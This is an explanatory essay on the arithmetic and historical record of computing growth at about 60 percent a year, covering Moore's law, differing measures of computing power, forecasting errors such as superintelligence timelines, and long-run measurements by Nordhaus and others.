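# Extrapolating computing growth at 60 percent a year: the arithmetic, the record and the limits

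## Where the 60 percent figure comes from and what it measures

Computers have become faster and cheaper at a roughly exponential pace since the 1940s. By several measures, their power has grown by about 50 to 60 percent a year for most of that time. Forecasters have extrapolated this rate over decades to estimate when machines would reach a given ability, such as human intelligence.

The 60 percent figure is the rounded annual growth rate implied by a chip industry rule of thumb that computer performance doubles every 18 months. Many people credit the rule to Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, who denied having said it. Moore's own law gives a different rate, for the number of components on a chip. Applying the growth rate of one quantity to another can make a forecast badly wrong.

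### Units and growth rates

Compute, or computing power, can mean either a machine's speed or the amount of calculation it does over some period, and the unit shows which is meant. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day, or 86,400 seconds, does 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both units, so readers have to work out the meaning from the context.

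Older sources give speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a single step that a processor carries out, such as adding two whole numbers, comparing them, or copying a number from memory. There is no fixed conversion between MIPS and FLOP/s, because one type of processor may need several instructions for a job that another type does in one.

The annual growth rate, g, is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. Growth of 60 percent means multiplication by 1.6 each year, and n years of growth at rate g multiply the starting figure by (1 + g)ⁿ. The doubling time T is the number of years after which this factor equals 2. Taking logarithms of both sides of (1 + g)^T = 2 gives

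T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

and solving for g instead gives g = 2^(1/T) − 1. A doubling time of 12 months therefore means growth of 100 percent a year, 18 months means 59 percent, and 24 months means 41 percent. Growth of exactly 60 percent a year has a doubling time of 17.7 months.

Some authors give growth as the continuous rate, ln(1 + g), where a reader would expect the annual rate g. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick 2006), a history, fitted a curve to the density of memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and reported growth of 31 percent a year, "or a doubling around every 26 months". By the formula above, a quantity that grows by 31 percent a year takes about 31 months to double. Mollick's two figures roughly agree if 31 percent is the continuous rate, in which case the density rose by about 36 percent a year. For growth of 60 percent a year, the continuous rate is 47 percent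 a year.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. At 60 percent a year a quantity gains one order of magnitude in 4.9 years.

Charts of computing power nearly always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that grows at a constant annual rate g forms a straight line on such a chart because its logarithm rises by ln(1 + g) every year. A steeper line means a higher rate, and a bend means the rate has changed. On an ordinary axis, the same data form a curve that seems to lie flat for years and then shoot up. Pemberton (2016), in *Powers of two*, showed that this apparent turning point, or "knee", is an artefact of the scale. The knee appears near the 15th doubling in a plot of 20 doublings, but in a plot of 40 the curve looks almost flat until the 26th.

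The logarithmic axis makes enormous changes look modest. Moore drew his first chart with one step for each doubling and later admitted that this scale made it hard to see that he was extrapolating from sixty components to sixty thousand.

### From Moore's law to 60 percent

In 1965 Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, or chips, which are single pieces of silicon that carry many electronic components. The magazine *Electronics* had asked him to forecast the next ten years of the industry. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but it also raises the odds that a defect ruins the whole chip. At any given time, there is therefore a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put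 that number at 50 for the current year and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970. It had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year", and he saw no reason why the rate should not hold for another ten years, so he projected 65,000 components by 1975.

Moore had little evidence for his forecast, which extended six years of data by another ten. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through five points. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that these were a single transistor from 1959, several circuits from one Fairchild product family, and a device with about sixty components that was still in the company's laboratory. In an interview with Engineer Live for the law's fortieth anniversary, he called the forecast "a pretty wild extrapolation".

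The points that Moore added over the next decade still fell close to the line. Mollick noticed that Moore's updated chart has no points between 1965 and 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that he had struggled to find any product from those years that came close to the limit of what was possible. He was charting the limit of what manufacturers could make, so he left out chips that fell short of it. Including the ordinary chips of those years would have made the line look much less regular.

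Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the trend into its causes to judge whether it could last. Doubling every year since 1959 had produced an increase of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips contributed a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "device and circuit cleverness", chiefly removing wasted space between components. He judged that this source was nearly exhausted because the charge-coupled device, a new type of memory chip that Intel was developing, packed its components so tightly that little wasted space remained. He therefore expected growth to slow, by the end of the decade, to about one doubling every two years.

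That two-year interval was itself rounded. Cleverness had supplied 6.7 of the 16 doublings since 1959, and the other two factors 9.3. Without cleverness, the same sixteen years would have brought one doubling every 21 months, or growth of about 50 percent a year. Moore rounded the share of cleverness up to one half "for simplicity's sake", as he put it in 2006, which gave a doubling every two years, or growth of 41 percent a year. He had also expected the slowdown to take five years, but it came at once. The new memory chips failed commercially because stray radiation corrupted their data.

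None of this gives a doubling time of 18 months. "I never said 18 months," Moore said in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997). *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* (Kanellos, 2003) reported a conference talk in which Moore traced the number to David House, an Intel executive. House had reasoned that if components doubled every two years, computer performance would double every 18 months. Performance could grow faster than the component count because smaller transistors also switch faster. If performance otherwise rose in step with the number of components, House's figure implies a further gain of about 12 percent a year from speed and design.

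Accounts of what House meant differ slightly. The reporter for eWeek, covering a talk by Moore at the same conference, took the 18 months to refer to the number of transistors. Moore's own recollection suggests House meant performance, since he told Engineer Live that the rule about computing power "probably came from Dave House". His caution is warranted because all of these accounts rely on his memory of someone else's remark. In another interview, Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, Moore said the industry had also doubled its transistor counts every 18 months "for a while". Kanellos put the actual doubling time of computer power at around 20 months, or 52 percent a year, which is slightly slower than House's forecast of 18 months.

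A quantity that doubles every 18 months grows by 58.7 percent a year, or about 60 percent, and many people may have done this calculation independently. One influential version comes from Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in website usability. In a column that Usable Web, a directory of articles on web design, dates to April 5, 1998, Nielsen proposed a law that the connection speed of a high-end internet user grows by 50 percent a year, and compared it with Moore's law. In his 2013 update, which a user copied to the VGChartz forum, Nielsen described Moore's law as a doubling of computer capabilities every 18 months and added that "this corresponds to about 60% annual growth".

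Later writers dropped the intermediate steps. Advanced Television's *Broadband improvements show 'Neilsen's Law'* quotes the president of a European trade body for fibre networks as saying that Moore himself saw computing power grow by 60 percent a year. Pemberton did the conversion correctly but wrongly dated the 18-month doubling period to Moore's revision of 1975. Intel's *Press Kit* on the subject still states the law as a doubling of transistors every two years.

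Rounding 58.7 percent up to 60 inflates a ten-year forecast by only about 8 percent. Confusing the two laws causes a much larger error. Applying 60 percent growth to a quantity that really grows at 41 percent makes the forecast 3.4 times too high after ten years.

### Five quantities that share a name

"Computing power" can refer to at least five different things.

Moore's law describes the number of components per chip, which does not directly measure how fast the chip works.

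House's rule describes the speed of one processor, measured in MIPS or FLOP/s. That speed depends on how many components the processor has, how quickly they switch and how well the designers have arranged them.

*Performance per dollar* is the computing speed a buyer gets for each inflation-adjusted dollar spent on hardware. It can rise without technical progress if manufacturers cut their prices.

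*Installed capacity* is the combined speed of all machines of a given kind in the world. It depends on how fast each machine is, how many people buy and how long they keep them. Totals like this can grow at a different rate from the speed of individual machines. Moore recalled that for a period in the 1970s, the total number of transistors the industry had ever made more than doubled every year.

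*Training compute* is the total number of operations a developer uses to train one AI model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on a body of data. Training compute is measured in FLOP, a count of operations, whereas the other measures of performance use a speed. A developer can increase it without better chips by using more chips or running them for longer. Since about 2010, the training compute of leading models has grown much faster than 60 percent a year.

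A chip's speed can rise without any increase in its number of components. Intel sold its 486 chip in a 20-MIPS version in 1989, a 27-MIPS version in 1990 and a 41-MIPS version in 1991. Mollick noted that all three had the same number of transistors, and the gains came from improvements to the design. Between 1990 and 1991 alone, speed rose by 52 percent.

The other three rates depend on prices, sales and use, and the figures used here for those are invented. Suppose a computer with this chip cost $2,000 in 1990 and $1,900 in 1991, after inflation. Suppose also that the world started with 10 million such computers, all with the 27-MIPS chip, and that buyers added 5 million with the 41-MIPS chip and scrapped none. Finally, suppose a laboratory trained its largest model on 10 of the older machines for 10 days in 1990 and on 20 of the newer ones for 15 days in 1991, and that one instruction in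 ten was a floating-point operation.

| Quantity | 1990 | 1991 | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | same design | same design | 0% |
| Speed of one processor | 27 MIPS | 41 MIPS | 52% |
| Performance per dollar | 13.5 MIPS per $1,000 | 21.6 MIPS per $1,000 | 60% |
| Installed capacity | 270 million MIPS | 475 million MIPS | 76% |
| Training compute of the largest model | 2.33 × 10¹³ FLOP | 1.06 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 356% |

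The rates differ because each quantity multiplies the speed of the chip by something else. Training compute, for instance, is speed times the number of machines times the running time. In the example these grew by factors of 1.52, 2 and 1.5, which multiply to 4.56. Only the first factor comes from better chips. The other two came from spending more money and waiting longer, and the laboratory can repeat the jump the following year only if it can increase both again.

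## What 60 percent a year adds up to

At 60 percent a year, a quantity grows tenfold every 4.9 years. This table shows how much it grows over longer periods, at that rate and at three rates close to it.

| Years | 40% a year | 50% a year | 60% a year | 70% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 14 |
| 10 | 29 | 58 | 110 | 202 |
| 20 | 840 | 3,300 | 12,000 | 41,000 |
| 30 | 24,000 | 190,000 | 1.3 million | 8.2 million |
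| 50 | 2.0 × 10⁷ | 6.4 × 10⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 4.1 × 10¹⁷ | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²³ |

Over fifty years, growth at 70 percent a year produces about 16,000 times as much as growth at 40 percent. Small errors in the rate compound into large errors in the total. The yearly factor 1.7 is only about 6 percent larger than 1.6, but over fifty years the totals differ by a factor of (1.7/1.6)⁵⁰, or about 21. Even rounding 58.7 percent up to 60 inflates a fifty-year forecast by almost half.

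One paper can use two such rates without appearing inconsistent. In *Simulations*, a guide to the pitfalls of computer modelling, Frenkel (2012) put the rise in computing speed over the previous sixty years at a factor of 10¹⁵, or 78 percent a year. For a later calculation, Frenkel took Moore's law to mean growth of about 58.5 percent a year, which would give a factor of only 10¹² over sixty years. The two figures may describe different things, since the fastest computers also gained speed by using more processors. But anyone who used the wrong rate to project another sixty years would be off by a factor of about 1,000.

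Growth rates from separate sources multiply, so adding them gives too low a total. The computer scientist Jim Gray got this slightly wrong in his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (1999), which attributed a yearly doubling of performance since 1985 to hardware that improved by 60 percent a year and software that improved by 40 percent. Those rates multiply to 1.6 × 1.4 = 2.24 a year, and over ten years the difference between 2.24 and 2 amounts to a factor of three. With hardware improving by 60 percent a year, software needs to improve by only 25 percent for performance to double.

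Computing power can grow enormously without having an enormous effect. In a January 2018 blog post, Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, wrote that computing power had grown by 60 percent a year for several decades, or "roughly ten-billion-fold". Growth that large takes 49 years at that rate. CITP called the increase "a big deal" but said it had not fundamentally changed human existence.

### A wrong target and a wrong rate

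Forecasters often use the table in reverse. They estimate how much computing power some ability requires, divide it by what machines have now, and ask how long growth will take to close the gap. If the gap is a factor F, the wait in years is

n = ln F / ln(1 + g)

Because the wait grows with the logarithm of F, even a very bad estimate of the target changes the date only modestly. If the true target is K times higher than the forecaster thought, the wait lengthens by ln K / ln(1 + g) years, however distant the original date was. At 60 percent a year, setting the target 1,000 times too low makes the forecast 14.7 years too early.

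If growth turns out to be 40 percent a year instead of 60, any given increase in computing will take 1.4 times as long, and at 20 percent it will take 2.6 times as long.

| Annual growth | Years for a 10¹⁰-fold rise | Extra years if the target is 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33 | 10 |
| 60% | 49 | 15 |
| 40% | 68 | 21 |
| 20% | 126 | 38 |

The relative importance of errors in the growth rate and the target therefore depends on how far away the target is. Growth of 40 percent a year instead of 60 delays a date ten years away by only four years, much less than a thousandfold error in the target would. The two errors shift the date equally when it is forecast to be 37 years away, and beyond that the error in the rate shifts it more.

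These forecasts seem robust because even a large error in the estimate of the computing power needed delays the predicted date by relatively few years. In the panel discussion *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Edward Rothstein objected that the human brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than the inventor Ray Kurzweil had assumed. Kurzweil replied that an error of a factor of a thousand would mean a delay of nine years, a million seventeen years and a billion twenty-six. These figures imply growth of 115 to 125 percent a year. At 60 percent, the delays would be 15, 29 and 44 years.

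Kurzweil's reply also assumes that growth continues through all of the extra years. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years. At 60 percent a year, making up a thousandfold error in the target takes about that long. If growth stops before machines reach the higher target, the forecast event never happens, rather than happening late.

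Bostrom's own forecast shows both kinds of error. He took two estimates of the speed needed to match a brain, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and asked when the fastest supercomputer would reach each. With a doubling time of 12 months, his dates were 2004 for the lower target and about 2015 for the higher one. With 18 months, they were 2008 and 2024. The slower rate thus delayed the lower target by four years and the higher one by nine. (His dates are rough: a thousandfold rise takes 10 years at the faster rate and 15 at the slower, slightly less than the gaps between them.)

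### Why the next doubling equals all of history

Gray argued that if processing power doubles every 18 months, the industry will build as much of it in the next 18 months as in all of history so far.

The legend of the inventor of chess shows why. He asked a king for one grain of wheat on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The physicist Bartlett pointed out in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* that each square receives one grain more than all the earlier squares together. For example, the fourth square gets 8 grains, while the first three hold 7 in total.

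The same holds for smooth growth. Suppose factories now build P units of computing capacity a year, and that this output has always grown at rate g. All past output then totals P / ln(1 + g), and output over the next doubling time equals that total. At 60 percent a year, nine tenths of all the capacity ever built is less than 4.9 years old.

Output need not have grown at the same rate throughout history, because after ten doublings at the current rate, everything older makes up only about a thousandth of the total. The argument does require total output to double, which Moore's law alone does not guarantee. If each new chip were twice as fast but factories made half as many, total output would not grow.

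Steady growth can make a recent period exceed all earlier history, so a statement that one did doesn't by itself show that growth is speeding up. Bartlett's example was President Carter's remark in 1977 that the world had used more oil in each of the two preceding decades than in all earlier history. Growth of 7 percent a year, which doubles consumption every ten years, is enough to produce that result.

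Computing capacity for AI currently doubles in less than Gray's 18 months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, so two thirds of the capacity at the end of the year was less than a year old. According to Epoch AI, the amount the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles about every nine months.

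### When it is quicker to wait

If machines improve fast enough, someone with a very long calculation can finish it sooner by starting later. Suppose the calculation would take N years on the best machine that a fixed budget can buy today, and that the same money buys 60 percent more speed each year. Someone who waits t years before buying a machine will finish after

t + N / 1.6ᵗ

years. Waiting adds to the first term and shrinks the second. The total is smallest where its derivative, 1 − N ln(1.6) / 1.6ᵗ, equals zero, which gives

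t = ln(N ln 1.6) / ln 1.6

This is positive only if N is greater than 1 / ln 1.6, or 2.13 years. A shorter calculation finishes earliest if it starts at once. For a longer one, the best plan is to wait until a new machine could do it in 2.13 years, because a further month of delay would then shorten the run by only about a month.

The saving is small near the threshold. A three-year calculation is best delayed by about nine months, which makes it finish less than two months sooner than if it started today. A ten-year calculation is best delayed by 3.3 years and finishes 5.4 years from today. One that would take a century on today's machine is best delayed by 8.2 years and finishes 10.3 years from today.

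*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking paper from December 1999 by Gottbrath, Bailin and three other astronomers at the University of Arizona, calculates when researchers would finish a long computation sooner by waiting for a faster machine. It assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and that the researchers have a fixed budget, buy one machine and keep it until the job is done. Under these assumptions, waiting saves time if the job would take more than 26 months on a machine bought today. For example, a calculation that would take 41.2 months finishes 3.25 months sooner if the researchers wait a year before buying the machine.

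Frenkel derived the same rule for two groups racing to solve a problem, one of which starts immediately while the other waits for a faster computer. His threshold was 2.17 years, and he stressed that this means elapsed time, not processor time. A job that needs a hundred processor-years but runs on a hundred processors at once takes only a year, so waiting gains nothing.

Frenkel called the assumption that nobody upgrades the computer "somewhat unrealistic", and the result depends heavily on it. If researchers could save their progress and move to a faster machine whenever one appeared, they should always start at once. At 60 percent a year, the ten-year calculation would then take 3.7 years, though they would have to pay for all those machines.

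Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the argument to AI developers. They asked when a developer with a fixed deadline should buy chips and start training a model to get the most computing per dollar by that date. The best length for the run is again 1 / ln(1 + g). They estimated that performance per dollar grew at the equivalent of 32 percent a year, which gives a run of 3.6 years.

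Anything else that improves while the developer waits makes the best run shorter. When Sevilla and colleagues added better algorithms, which they assumed a developer must choose at the start, the best length fell to 1.2 years. Adding rising budgets brought it down to 6.5 months. If the developer can spend new money on extra chips during the run, the developer has less reason to wait for a larger budget, and the best length rises again to 10.2 months. Developers who rent a small share of the available chips have a different incentive, because they can wait until shortly before the deadline and then train briefly on many more chips.

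Epoch AI used newer estimates of progress in hardware and algorithms to put the limit at about nine months. It also found that the training time of the largest language models had grown by about 40 percent a year since 2020. At that pace, training times would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

A puzzle at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested a long-term forecast of computing speed. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest designed a calculation that was meant to take 35 years and whose answer would open a time capsule. It required squaring a number about 80 trillion times, with each step depending on the last, so using many processors at once would not help. Rivest explained in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that he started from an estimate of 3,000 squarings a second. He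 expected this speed to rise by 22 percent a year until 2012 and by 7.5 percent a year after that.

A solver who kept the 1999 machine would have needed about 850 years. Rivest's figure of 35 years assumes that the solver keeps moving to faster machines. If computing speed had grown by a steady 60 percent a year, that solver would have finished in about 13 years. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) reported that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle 20 years after it was set.

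Fabrot started about 17 years after Rivest set the puzzle. According to Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, Fabrot's run took three years and three months and ended on April 15, 2019. That implies a speed roughly 250 times Rivest's starting figure, whereas Rivest's growth rates would have given about 18 times by 2016. Some of the difference may come from better programming, since Rivest based his estimate on the programming language Java.

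A second team began about three years after Fabrot and finished 25 days behind him, after a run of two months. It used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits its owner can rewire for a single task, and its machine was about twenty times as fast as Fabrot's. Three years of improvement in ordinary processors, even at 60 percent a year, would have made a machine only about four times as fast.

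## How steady the growth was over the twentieth century

Rivest's puzzle tested the speed of a single calculation over twenty years. Several researchers have measured computing power in general over much longer periods, and most of their averages lie between about 50 and 60 percent a year, but the growth was very uneven. In the most detailed record, the computing power a dollar could buy hardly improved before the Second World War, then grew at rates ranging from 24 to 110 percent a year in the decades after 1945.

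### The main measurements

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the Yale economist Nordhaus (2007), has the longest record. It covers the prices and performance of 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. One unit on its scale is the computing power of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. Nordhaus estimated the total gain over manual computing at 1.7 trillion-fold to 76 trillion-fold, depending on the measure. Speed alone rose about 2 trillion-fold, speed per inflation-adjusted dollar 7 trillion-fold, and the computing that an hour's wages could buy 73 trillion-fold.

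Nearly all of this gain came after 1940. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), an early draft of the study, put the improvement over the century before the war at "perhaps a factor of ten", or about 2 percent a year. In 1909 the manufacturer Burroughs advertised that its adding machine was six times as fast as a clerk. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four out of five events at a contest in Tokyo. Electronic machines ended this slow period. ENIAC, announced by the US War Department that same year, was about a thousand times as fast as earlier machines built from mechanical relays. Nordhaus's statistical test put the break in the trend at 1944, though neighbouring years fit the data almost as well.

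Nordhaus put growth since the war at 55 percent a year in a 2001 draft, "close to 50 percent" in the 2002 draft, *The Progress of Computing*, and 45 percent in the published version of 2007. The 2007 figure is a continuous rate, equivalent to annual growth of 57 percent. The drafts appear to use annual rates, because they describe a one- to five-trillion-fold gain since 1900 as 30 to 35 percent a year, and the continuous rate for that gain would be 27 to 29 percent. As annual rates, the three figures are therefore 55, 50 and 57 percent.

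The 2007 study also estimated a separate rate for each decade. In annual terms, performance per dollar grew as follows:

| Period | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | about 115 years |
| 1945–55 | 57% | 18 months |
| 1955–65 | 53% | 20 months |
| 1965–75 | 44% | 23 months |
| 1975–85 | 24% | 39 months |
| 1985–95 | 110% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 14 months |

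Ten years of growth at 24 percent a year multiply performance per dollar by about 9, and ten years at 110 percent multiply it by about 1,700. Only two of the changes in the growth rate between decades, the jumps in 1945 and 1985, are large compared with the margins of error. The slowdown after 1975 is borderline, and Nordhaus could not work out what caused it or exactly when it began.

In 1969 the network engineer Lawrence Roberts plotted processor throughput per dollar for 39 scientific computers released or planned for release between 1958 and 1972, to find out how often it pays to replace a computer. In *Beyond Moore's law*, Roberts (2000) recalled predicting that performance would double every 18.6 months, which is growth of 56 percent a year. When he later checked the forecast by adding personal computers from 1999, the doubling time over all 41 years came to 21 months, or 49 percent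 a year. Roberts called this "a remarkably small correction". The change in the rate is small, but over 41 years it lowers the total gain by a factor of eight.

Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, found that the speed of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009, a growth rate of 59 percent a year. They also measured energy efficiency, dividing the number of computations a machine does in an hour at full load by the electricity it uses in that hour. Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, or grew 56 percent a year. Efficiency grew faster in the era of vacuum tubes, doubling every 1.35 years until 1958, and slower in the era of separate transistors that followed.

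A straight line on a logarithmic chart fits the energy efficiency data closely. Koomey (2010) reported an R² of 0.983, which means that the line accounts for 98.3 percent of the variation in the logarithm of efficiency. But efficiency rose about a trillionfold over the period, so a decade of slower growth barely lowers R². Koomey's later analysis of the same data, *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, found such a slowdown after 2000, when the doubling time lengthened to 2.6 years, or growth of only 31 percent a year.

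The figure for installed capacity comes from a global inventory of information technology. In *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, Hilbert and López (2012) explained how they estimated that the combined speed of the world's general-purpose computers grew by 58 percent a year between 1986 and 2007. They estimated the total only for 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007. These years give three periods of growth, the minimum they considered necessary for judging the shape of a trend.

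### Comparing machines built sixty years apart

No test runs on both an adding machine and a modern PC, so researchers have to link several tests into a chain. If machine B is 10 times as fast as machine A on an old test, and machine C is 20 times as fast as B on a new one, then C counts as 200 times as fast as A, even if A could never run the new test.

Nordhaus's chain begins with the time a device takes to add two numbers, since nearly all commercial machines before the war did nothing else. To connect these devices with computers, he used a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

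power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

A word is the group of binary digits that a machine handles at once. The top of the fraction estimates how much information one operation delivers, and the bottom is the average time an operation takes, assuming an instruction mix of seven additions for every multiplication. In 1966 Kenneth Knight, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, based his mix on real work by counting the operations in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs. He also allowed for the time a machine spent reading data and printing results. Nordhaus used Knight's ratings for machines built up to about 1975.

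The choice of mix can change the growth rate a great deal. Suppose an old machine adds in 1 microsecond and multiplies in 10, while a new one also adds in 1 but multiplies in 2. With Moravec's mix, the new machine is 1.9 times as fast as the old one. If programs contain as many multiplications as additions, it is 3.7 times as fast. If the machines are five years apart, speed grew by 14 percent a year with Moravec's mix and by 30 percent with equal numbers.

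For later machines, Nordhaus relied on benchmarks, which are standard programs timed on each computer. Even MIPS ratings came to depend on a benchmark. By convention, the VAX 11-780, a minicomputer, was rated at exactly 1 MIPS, and a machine that ran a test program called Dhrystone ten times as fast was rated at 10 MIPS. Hilbert and López used this measure because MIPS figures were easy to find for the 1980s and 1990s, though they admitted that it favours some computer designs over others. The programs in the main alternative, a suite called SPEC, change every few years, which makes it difficult to build a consistent series.

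Different benchmarks can give different rates. On WorldBench, a set of tests of office programs, performance per dollar grew by 68 percent a year between 1992 and 2002. Nordhaus's index, which used a different selection of machines, grew by 86 percent a year over the same period. After ten years, the two differ by a factor of 2.7.

Errors like this could build up along a chain that spans a trillionfold gain. As a check, a colleague of Nordhaus timed a 1.7-gigahertz Dell PC on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The PC then came out at 470 billion times the power of a manual calculator by Moravec's formula, compared with 410 billion by the chained index. The close match is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how much more a modern computer is worth than an old one, because people now use computers for far more than adding and multiplying. The index probably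 understates this progress, since many of today's tasks were impossible on early machines and no ratio of speeds can capture that improvement. It also leaves out better software, as does Hilbert and López's total.

The growth rate also depends on the unit used to measure computing. *Trends in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts, 2015), a comparison of the datasets, describes two trends that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom fitted to John McCallum's data. MIPS per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years, or 51 percent a year, while FLOP/s per dollar rose tenfold every 7.7 years, or 35 percent a year. Over sixty years, total growth at these two rates differs by a factor of about 800.

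Any figure per dollar also depends on the adjustment for inflation. Nordhaus divided prices by a general price index. If he had divided them by wages, which rose faster, the average growth since the war would have been 60 percent a year instead of 57.

A larger question is what the price should include. In late 2005 Dell sold a computer for $809 whose processor cost $218, and the other $591 paid for the hard drive, case, software and so on. A buyer of an early computer paid almost entirely for computation. Nordhaus calculated that if computation made up a quarter of the price in 2005 and all of it in 1965, counting only the price of computation would raise the growth rate from 57 to 62 percent a year.

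Official statistics give much lower rates because they adjust computer prices for quality by estimating what buyers pay for features such as memory and disk size, rather than by measuring performance. The US government's index for personal computers and workstations implies that buyers got 37 percent more for their money each year between 1993 and 2004, while Nordhaus's measure of computing per dollar grew by 78 percent a year between 1990 and 2002. The official index may be a better guide to the value of a whole computer, but forecasting how much calculation a dollar will buy requires a measure of performance.

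### Was the growth faster than exponential?

Some researchers thought the growth rate itself was rising. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, plotted the computing power per dollar of 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 and labelled the result "faster than exponential". By his account, power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s (41 percent a year), every 18 months in the 1980s (59 percent) and every year in the 1990s (100 percent).

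Ray Kurzweil (2001) turned this observation into a general law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, which plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 well-known calculators and computers. He found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. In his view, the trend continued from mechanical devices through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits because whenever one technology reached its limits, another took over and improved faster.

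Kurzweil's explanation is a feedback loop in which better computers help people to design still better ones. The *Singularity is Near Appendix*, from his 2005 book, begins with a simple version. The speed of computation V is proportional to the world's knowledge W, and knowledge grows in proportion to V:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so W = W₀ e^(c₁c₂t)

This gives only ordinary exponential growth. To get acceleration, Kurzweil needs a second feedback, and his essay supplies one: as computers become more useful, people spend more on improving them. One way to express this is to let the constant c₂ grow at a steady rate r. Then dW/dt = k e^(rt) W, where k is a constant, and the solution is

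ln W = (k/r) e^(rt) + constant

The logarithm of W now grows exponentially, so the line on a logarithmic chart bends upwards. Kurzweil called this "double" exponential growth. The result depends on an assumption that the equations do not justify, which is that the extra resources keep growing at the same rate and remain just as productive.

In Nordhaus's figures, growth slowed for forty years after the war, jumped around 1985 and then eased again, rather than accelerating smoothly. They also show far less growth before the war than Kurzweil's do. Kurzweil's doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 multiplies computing per dollar by about 10,000, while Nordhaus's rates give a factor of about 12 over the same period, nearly all of it after 1945.

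The pre-war data are too poor to settle whether progress before 1945 was absent or merely slow. Nordhaus found information on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance of only 12 reasonably reliable, and estimates for a single machine could differ by a factor of three. His version is somewhat more reliable than Moravec's because he started from Moravec's data, found errors in them and checked the figures against original sources.

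Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the claim of acceleration statistically. They used six series on data storage, data transmission and computing speed, five of which went back to the nineteenth century, and kept only the machines that set a new record. To each series they fitted

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance and t is time. The parameter λ sets the shape of the curve, and α and β set its position and steepness. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by a constant amount each year, until the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In all six series λ was significantly below zero, so Nagy and colleagues rejected a single exponential.

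The poor fit of a single exponential does not establish that growth accelerated throughout. A series with almost no growth before 1945 and rapid growth afterwards would also fail that test, even if the rate was constant within each period. Nagy and colleagues therefore also fitted two exponentials joined at a break, and Kurzweil's double exponential. After a penalty for extra parameters, the joined exponentials scored better than the accelerating curve in five of the six series, while the double exponential scored worse than that curve in four. The differences were too small to choose between the three models.

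The curves nearly coincide over the years with data and diverge widely after that. Nagy and colleagues worried that someone free to choose where a trend breaks can describe it in almost any way. They also noted that allowing one break gives no reason to rule out another. But their accelerating curve cannot hold indefinitely, because no machine can be infinitely fast.

Better pre-war data could show whether the change in the 1940s was sudden or gradual. Data from after 2000 provide a clearer test of whether growth followed one accelerating curve or went through separate periods, because an accelerating curve requires ever shorter doubling times, while separate periods allow growth to slow down as well as speed up.

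The early evidence after 2000 was mixed. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Luke Muehlhauser and Rieber extended one of the series that Nagy and colleagues had used and found that MIPS per dollar was still growing exponentially. According to AI Impacts, their data show growth of 77 percent a year between 2000 and 2014. That is no faster than Nordhaus's rate for the years after 1995, and AI Impacts noticed a sharp slowdown in the last few years of the period. For the cheapest hardware available between about 2011 and 2017, AI Impacts estimated that FLOP/s per dollar would take 10 to 16 years to rise tenfold, which is 15 to 26 percent a year. Processors had stopped gaining speed in the old way in the mid-2000s.

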